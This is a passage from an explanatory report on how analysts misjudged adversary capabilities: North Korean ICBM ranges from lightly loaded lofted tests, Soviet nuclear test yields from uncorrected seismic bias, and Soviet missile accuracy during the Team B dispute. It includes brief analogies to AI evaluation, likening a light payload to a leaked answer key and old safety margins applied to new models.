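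| Schilling | 500–600 kg | 8,000 km |
| Elleman | 500 kg | 7,500–8,000 km |
| Postol, Schiller and Schmucker | 500–600 kg | Just under 6,000 km |

This method lets analysts choose a realistic payload, but errors in the reconstruction carry over into the range estimate. Analysts also adjust some assumptions so that the simulated missile matches the observed flight, which requires them to assume something about the test payload.

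The estimates also changed from one publication to another. After the Hwasong-14's first test, on 4 July 2017, John Schilling's *What is True and Not True About North Korea’s Hwasong-14 ICBM* (38 North, 2017) gave a range of up to 9,700 km with a 500 kg payload for a fully developed version of the missile. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the team of Theodore Postol, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker estimated a range of 3,650 to 5,000 miles (about 5,900 to 8,000 km) with a payload of 1,550 to 1,650 pounds (about 700 to 750 kg). The payload is heavier, and the upper end of the range is longer, than Elleman reports for the same team.

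Postol's team thought that very small test payloads had created a false impression of the missile's range. *North Korea's Hwasong-14, at a glance* (Mecklin, 2017) reports their conclusion that the missile would "with certainty" be unable to carry a North Korean atomic bomb to the mainland United States outside Alaska. A critique in NK News' *The Hwasong-14* accused Western analysts of underestimating North Korean missiles at their peril. By September, Postol more cautiously told the Los Angeles Times that North Korea probably could not yet deliver an atomic bomb to the United States, but that "we can't rule it out".

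### Evidence that the payload was light

Differences between the two Hwasong-14 tests suggested that the payload had changed, even before anyone had direct evidence of it. The missile climbed to about 2,800 km on 4 July and over 3,700 km on 28 July. *Assessing North Korea's Progress in Developing a Nuclear-armed ICBM* (Acton, 2018) lists Wright's calculated ranges for the two flights as 6,700 km and 10,400 km. Schilling suspected that North Korea had added engines to the upper stage, but he argued in 38 North's *What Next for North Korea's ICBM?* (2017) that this could not explain the whole improvement. He thought the payload had probably fallen from about 500 kg to between 300 and 350 kg. *Second North Korean ICBM Test Probably Used Lighter Payload* (Kim and Perrett) reports that the South Korean professor Jang Young-keun also inferred a lighter payload in the second test, but put the first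 at 900 kg.

Better evidence came from cameras on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, which filmed a glowing object falling at the time the missile came down. James Acton, Jeffrey Lewis and David Wright obtained the original footage from the broadcaster NHK and analysed it in *DPRK RV Video Analysis* (2018). They calibrated the images using landmarks whose positions were known, then calculated the object's height and speed at several points. To check their calibration of the better video, they used it to estimate the height of a nearby island, and the result was about 3% out.

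The object slowed from about 6.2 to 5.1 km per second while it was still high in the atmosphere. How quickly a falling object slows depends on its ballistic coefficient,

β = W / (C × A)

where W is its weight, C its drag coefficient and A the area it presents to the air. A heavy, streamlined object has a high coefficient and keeps its speed until it reaches the denser air lower down. Acton, Lewis and Wright estimated β in pounds per square foot for several objects that the cameras might have filmed.

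| Object | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 250 kg re-entry vehicle, falling nose first | 320 |
| 250 kg re-entry vehicle, tumbling | 45 |
| Upper stage with a 500 kg re-entry vehicle attached, tumbling | 40 |
| Upper stage with a 100 kg re-entry vehicle attached, tumbling | 20 |
| Upper stage alone, tumbling | 15–25 |
| Object in the video | About 20 |

They assumed that a re-entry vehicle with a realistic mock warhead would weigh at least 250 kg, and thought 500 kg more likely. The object in the video was evidently not such a vehicle. Since the cameras showed only one object, they concluded that it was probably the missile's upper stage, alone or with a light re-entry vehicle still attached. They suggested that North Korea may have reduced the payload to exaggerate what the missile could do.

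If the missile carried a light payload in the tests, that would explain most of the disagreement over its range. Wright's 10,400 km would be roughly right for the missile as North Korea flew it, and the shorter estimates would apply to the same missile carrying a nuclear warhead. Elleman reports that his own reconstruction and those by Schilling and Postol's team all give the same range as Wright's method when the payload is 150 to 200 kg. He concluded that the Hwasong-14 could carry a nuclear weapon to Alaska, Hawaii and perhaps Seattle, but not to Chicago or New York.

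The agreement is less exact than Elleman suggests. He reads the video analysis as showing "with reasonable confidence" that the re-entry vehicle weighed 200 kg or less. The paper says "lighter than about 250 kg", and only if the vehicle was still attached to the upper stage. It also could not rule out a heavy vehicle that separated, fell nose first and began to glow only after thick cloud had hidden it, though it describes this as somewhat unlikely. Schilling estimated the test payload at 300 to 350 kg, well above the 150 to 200 kg at which Elleman says Schilling's model agrees with Wright's.

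These differences matter because a little extra weight can greatly reduce a missile's range. Elleman calculates that increasing the Hwasong-14's payload from 250 to 300 kg shortens its maximum range by roughly 1,600 km. That rate cannot apply to every 50 kg added, because his range estimates fall by only 2,400 to 2,900 km in total as the payload rises from 150–200 kg to 500 kg. But even a much smaller effect would be enough to put a city in or out of range.

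A light payload raises a missile's apparent range. The flight was real, but it did not show that the missile could do the same with a warhead. Most limits on an AI test, such as a token cap, lower the score. A light payload is more like a leaked answer key, which raises the score.

### What a steep flight shows about re-entry

The Hokkaido video first attracted attention because Elleman took the object in it to be the re-entry vehicle breaking up. 38 North's *Video Casts Doubt on North Korea’s Ability to Field an ICBM* (2017) argued that North Korea might not be able to protect a warhead during re-entry. Acton, Lewis and Wright concluded that the video gave no information about North Korea's progress on re-entry vehicles, because it probably did not show one carrying a realistic mock warhead.

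Even a confirmed break-up would have been hard to interpret. Acton, Lewis and Wright calculated that the steep path on 28 July would have subjected a re-entry vehicle to more than twice the peak force and heating rate of a standard 10,000 km flight, but that the standard flight would have exposed it to about 20% more heat in total. A vehicle might therefore fail the test but survive in use, or the reverse. An empty vehicle is also more likely to tumble, because a warhead's weight helps keep it pointing forward. Acton cites a press report that the CIA thought the design would probably work on a minimum-energy trajectory, although the vehicle had broken up in the test.

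A flatter flight gives a better test of re-entry. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told The Jakarta Post (2022) that a long flight over Japan exposes a re-entry vehicle to heat and stress closer to what it would meet in real use. The missile must also be fast enough. Wright estimated that re-entry heating for the shorter-range missile North Korea fired over Japan in August 2017 was about half that for a missile with a range of 10,000 km.

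### The Hwasong-12 over Japan

The missile fired in August was the Hwasong-12, which uses the same main engine as the Hwasong-14. It has flown both on steep test flights and on flights over Japan, so analysts can compare the range calculated from the steep flights with the distances it covered on the others.

In a lofted test on 14 May 2017, the Hwasong-12 rose about 2,100 km and landed 787 km away. Wright (2017), in *North Korea’s Missile in New Test Would Have 4,500 km Range*, first estimated a maximum range of 4,500 km, then raised it to about 4,800 km when North Korea published its own figures. Lewis, in *North Korea’s Hwasong-12 Missile*, describes a reconstruction from photographs and video that gave about 4,500 km with a 500 kg payload. Postol's team again projected a shorter range, 2,100 miles (about 3,400 km) with a similar payload.

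The August flight covered only 2,700 km. Wright (2017), in *North Korea’s Missile Test over Japan*, considered three explanations.

- *A heavier payload.* Even if the missile had carried an empty re-entry vehicle of 150 kg in May, it would have needed about 1,300 kg in August to fall so short. Wright thought this unlikely.
- *An unusually low path.* A missile can lose range by flying too flat as well as too steeply. But to land at 2,700 km it would have had to stay below about 150 km, and it reportedly reached 550 km. The flight would also have been much shorter than the one observers reported.
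- *A shorter engine burn.* If the engines stopped about eight seconds early, Wright's model followed the reported path.

Wright favoured the early-shutdown explanation, but could not tell whether North Korea had planned the shutdown or a fault had caused it. Either way, the flight was a poor guide to the missile's maximum range. Taking 2,700 km as the maximum would have put Guam, a US island about 3,400 km from North Korea, out of reach. Another Hwasong-12 flight in September 2017 showed that the missile could reach Guam, according to *North Korea Tests Missile over Japan* (2022), from the Washington research institute CSIS.

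In October 2022 North Korea fired what was probably another Hwasong-12 over Japan. Japan's defence ministry said it flew 4,600 km, as Grevatt (2022) reports for the defence publisher Janes. This is close to the range Wright and Lewis had calculated from the steep flight five years earlier. It supports their estimates but does not fully confirm them, because Janes said only that the missile could have been a Hwasong-12, and the payload was again unknown. NK News' *North Korea’s longest missile test to date points to new reentry vehicle* notes that the missile flew 800 km farther than before and suggests that this was because the payload had changed.

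### Later tests

The ICBM tests of November 2017, March 2022, December 2023 and October 2024 gave analysts no such check on the range of North Korea's larger missiles, because all four were lofted. In November 2017 the Hwasong-15 rose 4,475 km, and Wright used that height to calculate a range of 13,000 km. Acton found no public evidence of whether the missile had carried a mock warhead, but had little doubt that it could reach much of the mainland United States with a real one. It is larger than the Hwasong-14 and can carry more weight over the same distance.

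The missile tested in March 2022 reached a height of 6,248.5 km. In October 2024 the Hwasong-19 flew for 86 minutes and reached a height of 4,350 miles (about 7,000 km), according to International Business Times' *Everything We Know About North Korea's Latest Missile Launch*. Janes describes this as the greatest height of any North Korean ICBM. The increase suggests a more powerful missile, but a lighter payload would also have raised the peak, as it probably did for the Hwasong-14.

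Technical studies still have to assume a payload. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) modelled the Hwasong-15 to study whether the United States could shoot it down. It assumed that the missile carried 400 kg in its 2017 test, a figure it described only as plausible, and would carry 675 kg in an attack. The weight of a real North Korean warhead remains unconfirmed, as does the payload in the Hwasong-14 test of 28 July 2017.

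Newer missiles may carry a different payload. Arms Control Today's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles* reports that the shape of the Hwasong-20's nose suggests the missile may be meant to carry several warheads. 38 North's *A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, North Korea had not flown the Hwasong-20 and had flown the Hwasong-19 only once. In November, Zwirko's *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (2026) reported satellite images that suggested another long-range engine test, this time on the ground. Such a test can help show how powerful an engine is, but the missile's range also depends on the weight it carries.

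## Warhead yield estimated from seismic signals

Analysts overrated the Hwasong-14 because they did not know what it carried. With Soviet nuclear tests, the United States measured the shaking of the ground well but converted those measurements into explosive power with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. The rock under the Soviet test sites is different, so the formula made Soviet explosions look much larger than they were. The overestimates helped support repeated American accusations through the 1980s that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty.

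### The treaty and its limit

US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It bans underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

The limit was a political choice. In *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) recalls that negotiators left the number blank in the draft text. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control director recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the American offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. American experts thought seismic stations outside the Soviet Union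 could monitor any of these limits.

Both countries said they would observe the limit from 31 March 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. The delay made yields harder to estimate. Only after ratification would the treaty require the two countries to exchange the yields of some past tests and geological data on their test sites. Until then, American seismologists had almost no Soviet explosions of known yield to check their formula against.

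### From shaking to kilotons

An underground explosion produces several kinds of seismic waves. The United States relied mainly on P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth as sound travels through air and usually reach a station first. Distant stations can detect them even when the explosion is small. Estimating a yield from P waves takes three steps.

1. Seismologists measure the largest P wave in the first few seconds at each station, correct for distance and average the results into a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means a wave ten times as large.
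2. They adjust for the geology of the test site.
3. They convert the adjusted magnitude into a yield.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general relation as

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that seismologists find by fitting the relation to explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for how well seismic waves travel from a particular test site. The government kept its values of A and B secret, but the data behind them came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

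Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada, arranged to give the yield directly:

log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

where m is the P-wave magnitude. The logarithm turns a small error in magnitude into a large error in yield. The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had magnitudes of up to about 6.2. In Nevada, an explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of 600 to 700 kilotons, at least four times the limit.

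### Why the same explosion looked larger in Kazakhstan

Nevada lies in a geologically young and active region, where the deep rock is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits them well. An explosion there produces larger P waves at distant stations than the same explosion in Nevada, and seismologists call the difference in magnitude the bias.

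The United States had seen the effect in its own 1965 Longshot test, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island that does not have Nevada's hot rock beneath it. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true yield.

Seismologists could estimate the bias for the Soviet sites by comparing P waves with surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock. When explosions in Nevada and the Soviet Union produced equally strong surface waves, the Soviet P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units higher, meaning the P waves were about twice as large. The review chapter *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* describes long arguments over the figure, with some comparisons inside the United States suggesting as little as 0.1. Most experts accepted 0.3 to 0.4 only after the seismologist Otto Nuttli's study of Lg waves, which travel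 through the Earth's crust, implied a bias of about 0.35.

The Nevada formula worked well in Nevada, and its error appeared only when analysts applied it elsewhere. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it applies a safety margin measured on older models to a new one.

### The correction of 1977

When the two countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above it. The Carter administration complained privately in Moscow, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields.

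Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 and say the evidence in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. Evernden had helped discover the bias and had argued for a larger correction at the time, so he was not a neutral judge.

The low correction acted as a safety margin that made the United States less likely to miss a real violation but more likely to accuse a country that was testing just under the limit. Such a margin may be sensible for a military planner preparing for the worst, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether another country has broken a treaty, because it can make a permitted test look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for these accusations.

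### Recalculating the Soviet tests

Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, relied less on Nevada by starting with surface waves. An explosion can release natural stress in the surrounding rock, producing extra waves that distort the estimate, so they used Soviet tests where this effect was small. They calculated yields from the surface waves, then used those yields to calibrate the P-wave formula for the Kazakh site. The seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating had claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons.

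Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from P waves and again from surface waves. Without a bias correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. The official correction of 0.2 was too small to make the two sets agree. A correction of 0.35 worked well for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk. A separate method based on the travel times of P waves also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. With these corrections, the estimated combined yield of all Soviet underground tests fell from 59 megatons to 19.

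Even so, the estimated yields of the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk were 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh considered that the tests might have been slightly over the limit, that the bias might be larger still, or that the rock or small errors in the formula might have distorted the estimates. They expected the explanation to be seismological, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

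The Office of Technology Assessment's study includes yield estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. They used a correction of 0.35.

| Date | Yield from P waves (kilotons) | Average of P-wave and surface-wave yields (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | Not available |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
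| 4 July 1982 | 158 | Not available |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | Not available |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | Not available |

The P-wave yields average about 153 kilotons, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered all six consistent with the limit. Sykes and colleagues had chosen the correction of 0.35 to make the P-wave data agree with the surface-wave data, so the surface waves are not a fully independent check.

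Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction and still got higher yields because the two groups used different formulas, and a correction works only with the formula it belongs to. The type of rock around the explosion also matters. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, puts the bias at 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock. Most American tests took place in softer rock than the Soviet ones, which raises the overall difference to about 0.4 to 0.5.

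### How uncertain the estimates were

Seismologists usually express the uncertainty of a yield estimate as a factor. With a factor of 2, there is a 95% chance that the true yield lies between half and twice the best estimate. The US government normally gave a factor of 2 for Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could reduce the uncertainty below that.

| Method | Uncertainty factor near 150 kilotons |
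|---|---|
| Usual US government figure | 2 |
| Several wave types combined, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 |
| Several wave types combined, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 |

Combining several types of wave reduces random errors, which raise some estimates and lower others. It cannot remove an error in the bias correction, which affects every P-wave estimate from the site in the same direction. To reduce that error, seismologists needed to establish the yields of some explosions at the Soviet site by other means.

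Random errors alone would make some legal tests look illegal. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates should come out above it. Under some methods, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests after 1974 had best estimates above the limit. With the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to break it.

### The effect on estimates of Soviet warheads

The United States also used test yields to judge the power of Soviet weapons, so the overestimates affected those judgments as well as the treaty dispute. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes and Davis (1987) concluded from recalculated test yields that analysts had generally overestimated the power of those weapons. They also concluded that observing the treaty had restrained Soviet development of nuclear warheads.

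Evernden and Marsh describe a check that used evidence from outside seismology. The CIA had estimated that the warheads on several Soviet missiles deployed in the 1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction of 0.2, five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 had estimated yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, a range that matched no known purpose for a Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 lowered the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons, which fitted the CIA's estimates. The check assumes that the Soviet Union tested these warheads at full power. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* also reports a cluster of six tests near 500 kilotons, several of which seemed to involve warheads for missiles that entered service in the late 1970s.

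Lower estimates did not necessarily reassure officials. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, much smaller than those of 1974. The witness argued that an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons had therefore become more militarily significant, because it would come closer to a warhead's full yield.

### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

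*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, called any bias correction "at best an educated guess". It also made an argument that did not require knowing the bias. The largest Soviet tests took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, so their waves crossed similar rock and analysts could compare them with one another. Tests after 1978 appeared about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near the limit of 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. The later tests could have been legal only if the Soviet Union had kept the earlier ones to half the limit or less for almost three years, which Heritage found hard to believe of a country with new missiles to arm and, in its view, a long record of stretching agreements.

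The comparison is good evidence that the yields rose, but estimating their size from it requires an assumption about how the Soviet Union would behave. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the same site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. It also reported speculation that the Soviet Union had later moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Sykes later estimated that the Soviet Union conducted only three tests between 120 and 400 kilotons from 1970 until June 1979, all in 1972 and 1973. This makes a period of smaller tests after 1976 much less surprising.

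The new missiles did not require illegal tests either. Both countries could test larger warheads for almost two years after signing the treaty, before they began observing its limit. The United States used that time to test designs for its own future missiles, as the director of one of its weapons laboratories told Congress.

Sykes also found that the bias varied within Shagan River, so Heritage was wrong to assume that it was the same for every test there. Sykes added 0.145 units to P-wave magnitudes from the north-eastern part to make them comparable with those from the south-west. However, the largest magnitudes rose by about 0.4 units after 1976, so a move from one part of the site to another could explain only some of the increase.

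In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Doubt about a country's compliance is a reason to seek better measurements, but it isn't evidence that the country is cheating.

The Defense Department had also told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that, with an uncertainty factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring more than 600. A country planning to cheat cannot control whether random error raises or lowers the estimate, and each further illegal test makes detection more likely. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the original uncertainty partly for this reason.

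That reply does not address a possible error in the bias correction. If the United States corrected too much, every illegal test would look smaller than it was. But several separate kinds of evidence, including surface waves, travel times and the temperature of the rock, supported a large correction. A statistical study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

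Most of this evidence was indirect, as the critics said and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged. In 1987 a Defense Department official complained that seismologists were extrapolating from tests and rock far from the Soviet Union. That year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations inside the country, which could have supplied some of the missing data. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials used the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. Both worked for organisations that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they also had a stake in the dispute.

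### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The two governments had agreed that both explosions would have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The visitors used a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. In the American version, called CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The result depends on the rock near the explosion but not on the rock deep beneath the test site. The method could therefore give seismologists the independent yield estimate they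 needed.

According to figures in the New York Times, repeated by Sykes, the American team measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team measured it at 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. Their formulas predated the experiment and owed nothing to the on-site measurements, so this was a much better test than fitting a correction to old data. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* concludes that the experiments finally confirmed the bias and the seismologists' estimate of its size.

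The comparison is limited because neither government had published the official yields when Sykes wrote in 1991, and because one explosion could not calibrate the whole Soviet site. Surface-wave measurements alone were also consistent with a yield as high as 145 kilotons.

The Nevada explosion showed that measurements close to a test can also suggest a violation where there was none. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, but its stated uncertainty factor of 1.3 meant that the yield could have been below the limit. American officials insisted that it clearly was, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 kilotons from distant Soviet seismic stations.

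### Soviet data and the 1990 protocol

The two countries also exchanged technical data in June 1988, more than twelve years after they began observing the limit. Each gave the other the yields of five earlier tests, but those yields remained secret. In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for some Soviet tests from 1961 to 1972. Heritage had warned that the Soviet Union could supply false yields to make all its tests look smaller, so outsiders needed a way to check the reported yields.

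Sykes took explosions of known yield from several parts of the world, adjusted their magnitudes to match conditions at Shagan River and fitted a formula without the newly published yields. Adding those yields barely changed the result. The version that included them was

m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

with m again the P-wave magnitude. Sykes then combined P waves with Lg waves to estimate individual yields. Two tests that Soviet scientists had listed at 165 and 140 kilotons came out at 154 and 138. The agreement makes large-scale falsification of the published yields unlikely.

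With the new formula, five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimated yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, above the limit. Sykes considered all of them consistent with compliance but could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. The highest estimate was for the test of 27 October 1984, which the Office of Technology Assessment's study had listed at 140 kilotons. A better formula could therefore settle whether the Soviet Union was testing at twice the limit, but the yield of a single test could still be uncertain by tens of kilotons.

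In February 1990, the US government softened its accusation that violations were likely, saying in its annual report to Congress that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two countries also agreed on a new protocol of verification rules attached to the treaty. For tests of 50 kilotons or more, each country could record seismic waves at three named stations on the other's territory and make hydrodynamic measurements near the explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* adds that on-site inspections applied to planned tests above 35 kilotons. Each country could then use a few measurements near explosions to calibrate the seismic formula for each site, rather than rely on a formula from another site.

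The Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December, according to the Arms Control Association. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) reports that more recent American complaints concern Russia's duty to give notice of tests rather than yields above 150 kilotons.

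## Missile accuracy estimated from observed flight tests

American analysts watched Soviet missile tests from a distance and estimated how close the warheads would land to their targets in a war. They had no known values to check these estimates against, whereas seismologists eventually got a few known yields to check their formulas against when American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions on site. After the Cold War, outsiders gained access to Soviet papers with the Soviet military's own figures, which showed that the missiles had been much less accurate than the Americans believed.

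### Circular error probable

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads should fall. A CEP of 400 metres means that half should land within 400 metres of the target, so a lower CEP means a more accurate missile.

Accuracy matters most in an attack on missile silos, which are small, reinforced targets. If misses spread around the target in a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the chance that one warhead lands close enough to destroy a silo is

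P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo. When the CEP equals R, the chance is 50% by definition. It rises to about 94% if the CEP is half of R and falls to about 16% if the CEP is twice R. An error in the estimated CEP therefore matters most when the CEP is close to R. A more powerful warhead increases R, but only slowly, and halving the CEP helps about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

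### What analysts could see and what they assumed

The United States followed Soviet missile tests with radar and other remote sensors. These can help show where a warhead comes down, but not where the Soviet engineers meant it to land, so analysts had to assume an aim point, or several for a missile with several warheads. A tight group of impacts could come from a very accurate missile or from one that kept missing in the same direction.

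Analysts also had to judge the quality of the guidance system, which uses gyroscopes to track direction and accelerometers to measure changes in speed. *National Intelligence Estimate*, an early estimate reprinted by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described its accuracy data as "far from exact". It relied heavily on the general state of the technology and on comparison with American missiles. It estimated a theoretical CEP of about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) and a real CEP nearer 3.

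The test route also made accuracy harder to estimate. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, notes that the Soviet Union tested its missiles over about 6,300 km, from Baykonur in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula. Soviet and American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 km apart. Even someone who knew every miss distance in the tests would have had to adjust the figures for the longer flight.

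### The dispute of 1975

The US intelligence agencies jointly assessed Soviet nuclear forces in a yearly National Intelligence Estimate. In December 1975 the officials responsible for the estimate met the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, the officials had barely begun to present their findings when Foster and Teller interrupted them over missile accuracy.

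Foster complained that the estimate left out the physicist Albert Latter's alternative method for working out the accuracy of an older missile, the SS-9. Howard Stoertz, presenting the estimate, replied that the agencies' best analysts had examined Latter's method and rejected it, but that there was almost no prospect of refuting it with information from remote sensors. Analysts could not combine the two methods, because each stood alone and gave a different answer. Teller told the board that the difference mattered as much as an eightfold increase in warhead yield, which implies that one method's CEP was about twice the other's.

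Teller also objected that the estimate used the language of rigorous science when two groups of experts could read the same evidence differently. The criticism was fair, given what Stoertz had just conceded, but it applied equally to Latter's result, and Teller offered no way to tell which method was right.

The two sides also disagreed about what an estimate is for. Foster wanted the best and worst cases that the data would support. George Carver, a senior intelligence official, thought policymakers needed a judgement of what was most likely. The estimate already covered a wide range. Stoertz showed charts in which Soviet missiles could pose a major threat to American silos by about 1977 under the most threatening assumptions, and by the early 1980s under the best estimate.

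### Team B

The board wanted a group of outsiders to examine the same secret data and write a competing assessment. William Colby, the head of US intelligence, resisted the idea in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it the next year. The outsiders became known as Team B and worked in three panels. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) explains that two panels worked on technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence, and the third on Soviet objectives. The best-known report, Team B's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), came from the panel on objectives.

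The outsiders had good reason to distrust the official estimates. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, reports that estimators in 1964 expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, when it had 1,371 launchers in service. Forecasts made in the following years were also too low. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* defended the CIA's record against a senator's attack but accepted that the complaint about these forecasts was fair. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in the Senate committee's report that, after such errors, it was reasonable to choose panel members who disagreed with the estimators. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap".

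The missile gap, however, was an overestimate. In December 1957 estimators forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and Garthoff gives the actual number as four. Foster was therefore wrong to tell the board in 1975 that American intelligence had always underestimated Soviet capabilities. The low forecasts of the 1960s were also weak evidence about missile accuracy, because they came largely from a mistaken belief that Soviet leaders would be content with a small force.

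The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the technical panels had contributed constructively, with real give and take between the two sides. It was much more critical of the panel on objectives, saying its membership had made the outcome "predetermined". It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

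Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported Team B, objected that the committee had examined the procedure without asking which side was right. He thought nobody could judge an estimate's quality without knowing how accurate it was. At the time, nobody outside the Soviet Union could check whether the estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were right.

### The estimates and the Soviet figures

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying its first missiles that could send each of several warheads to a different target. The West called the three types the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American intelligence put their CEP at about 470 metres and expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 metres. After Team B's review, official estimates for the missiles already in service generally assumed about 400 metres.

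The Soviet Union then started testing modernised versions of all three in October 1977. The changes were mostly to the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads. Podvig thinks American analysts mistook these versions for the next generation of missiles, arriving several years early, and credited them with the accuracy they had expected of that generation.

Podvig's Soviet figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

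| Missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP from Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, deployed from 1974 | 470 m in 1974, about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
| Modernised versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The 1974 estimate overstated the accuracy of the first missiles, and the revision after Team B was even farther from the Soviet figure. The modernised missiles were about as accurate as American analysts had thought the first ones were. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and deployed them in the late 1980s.

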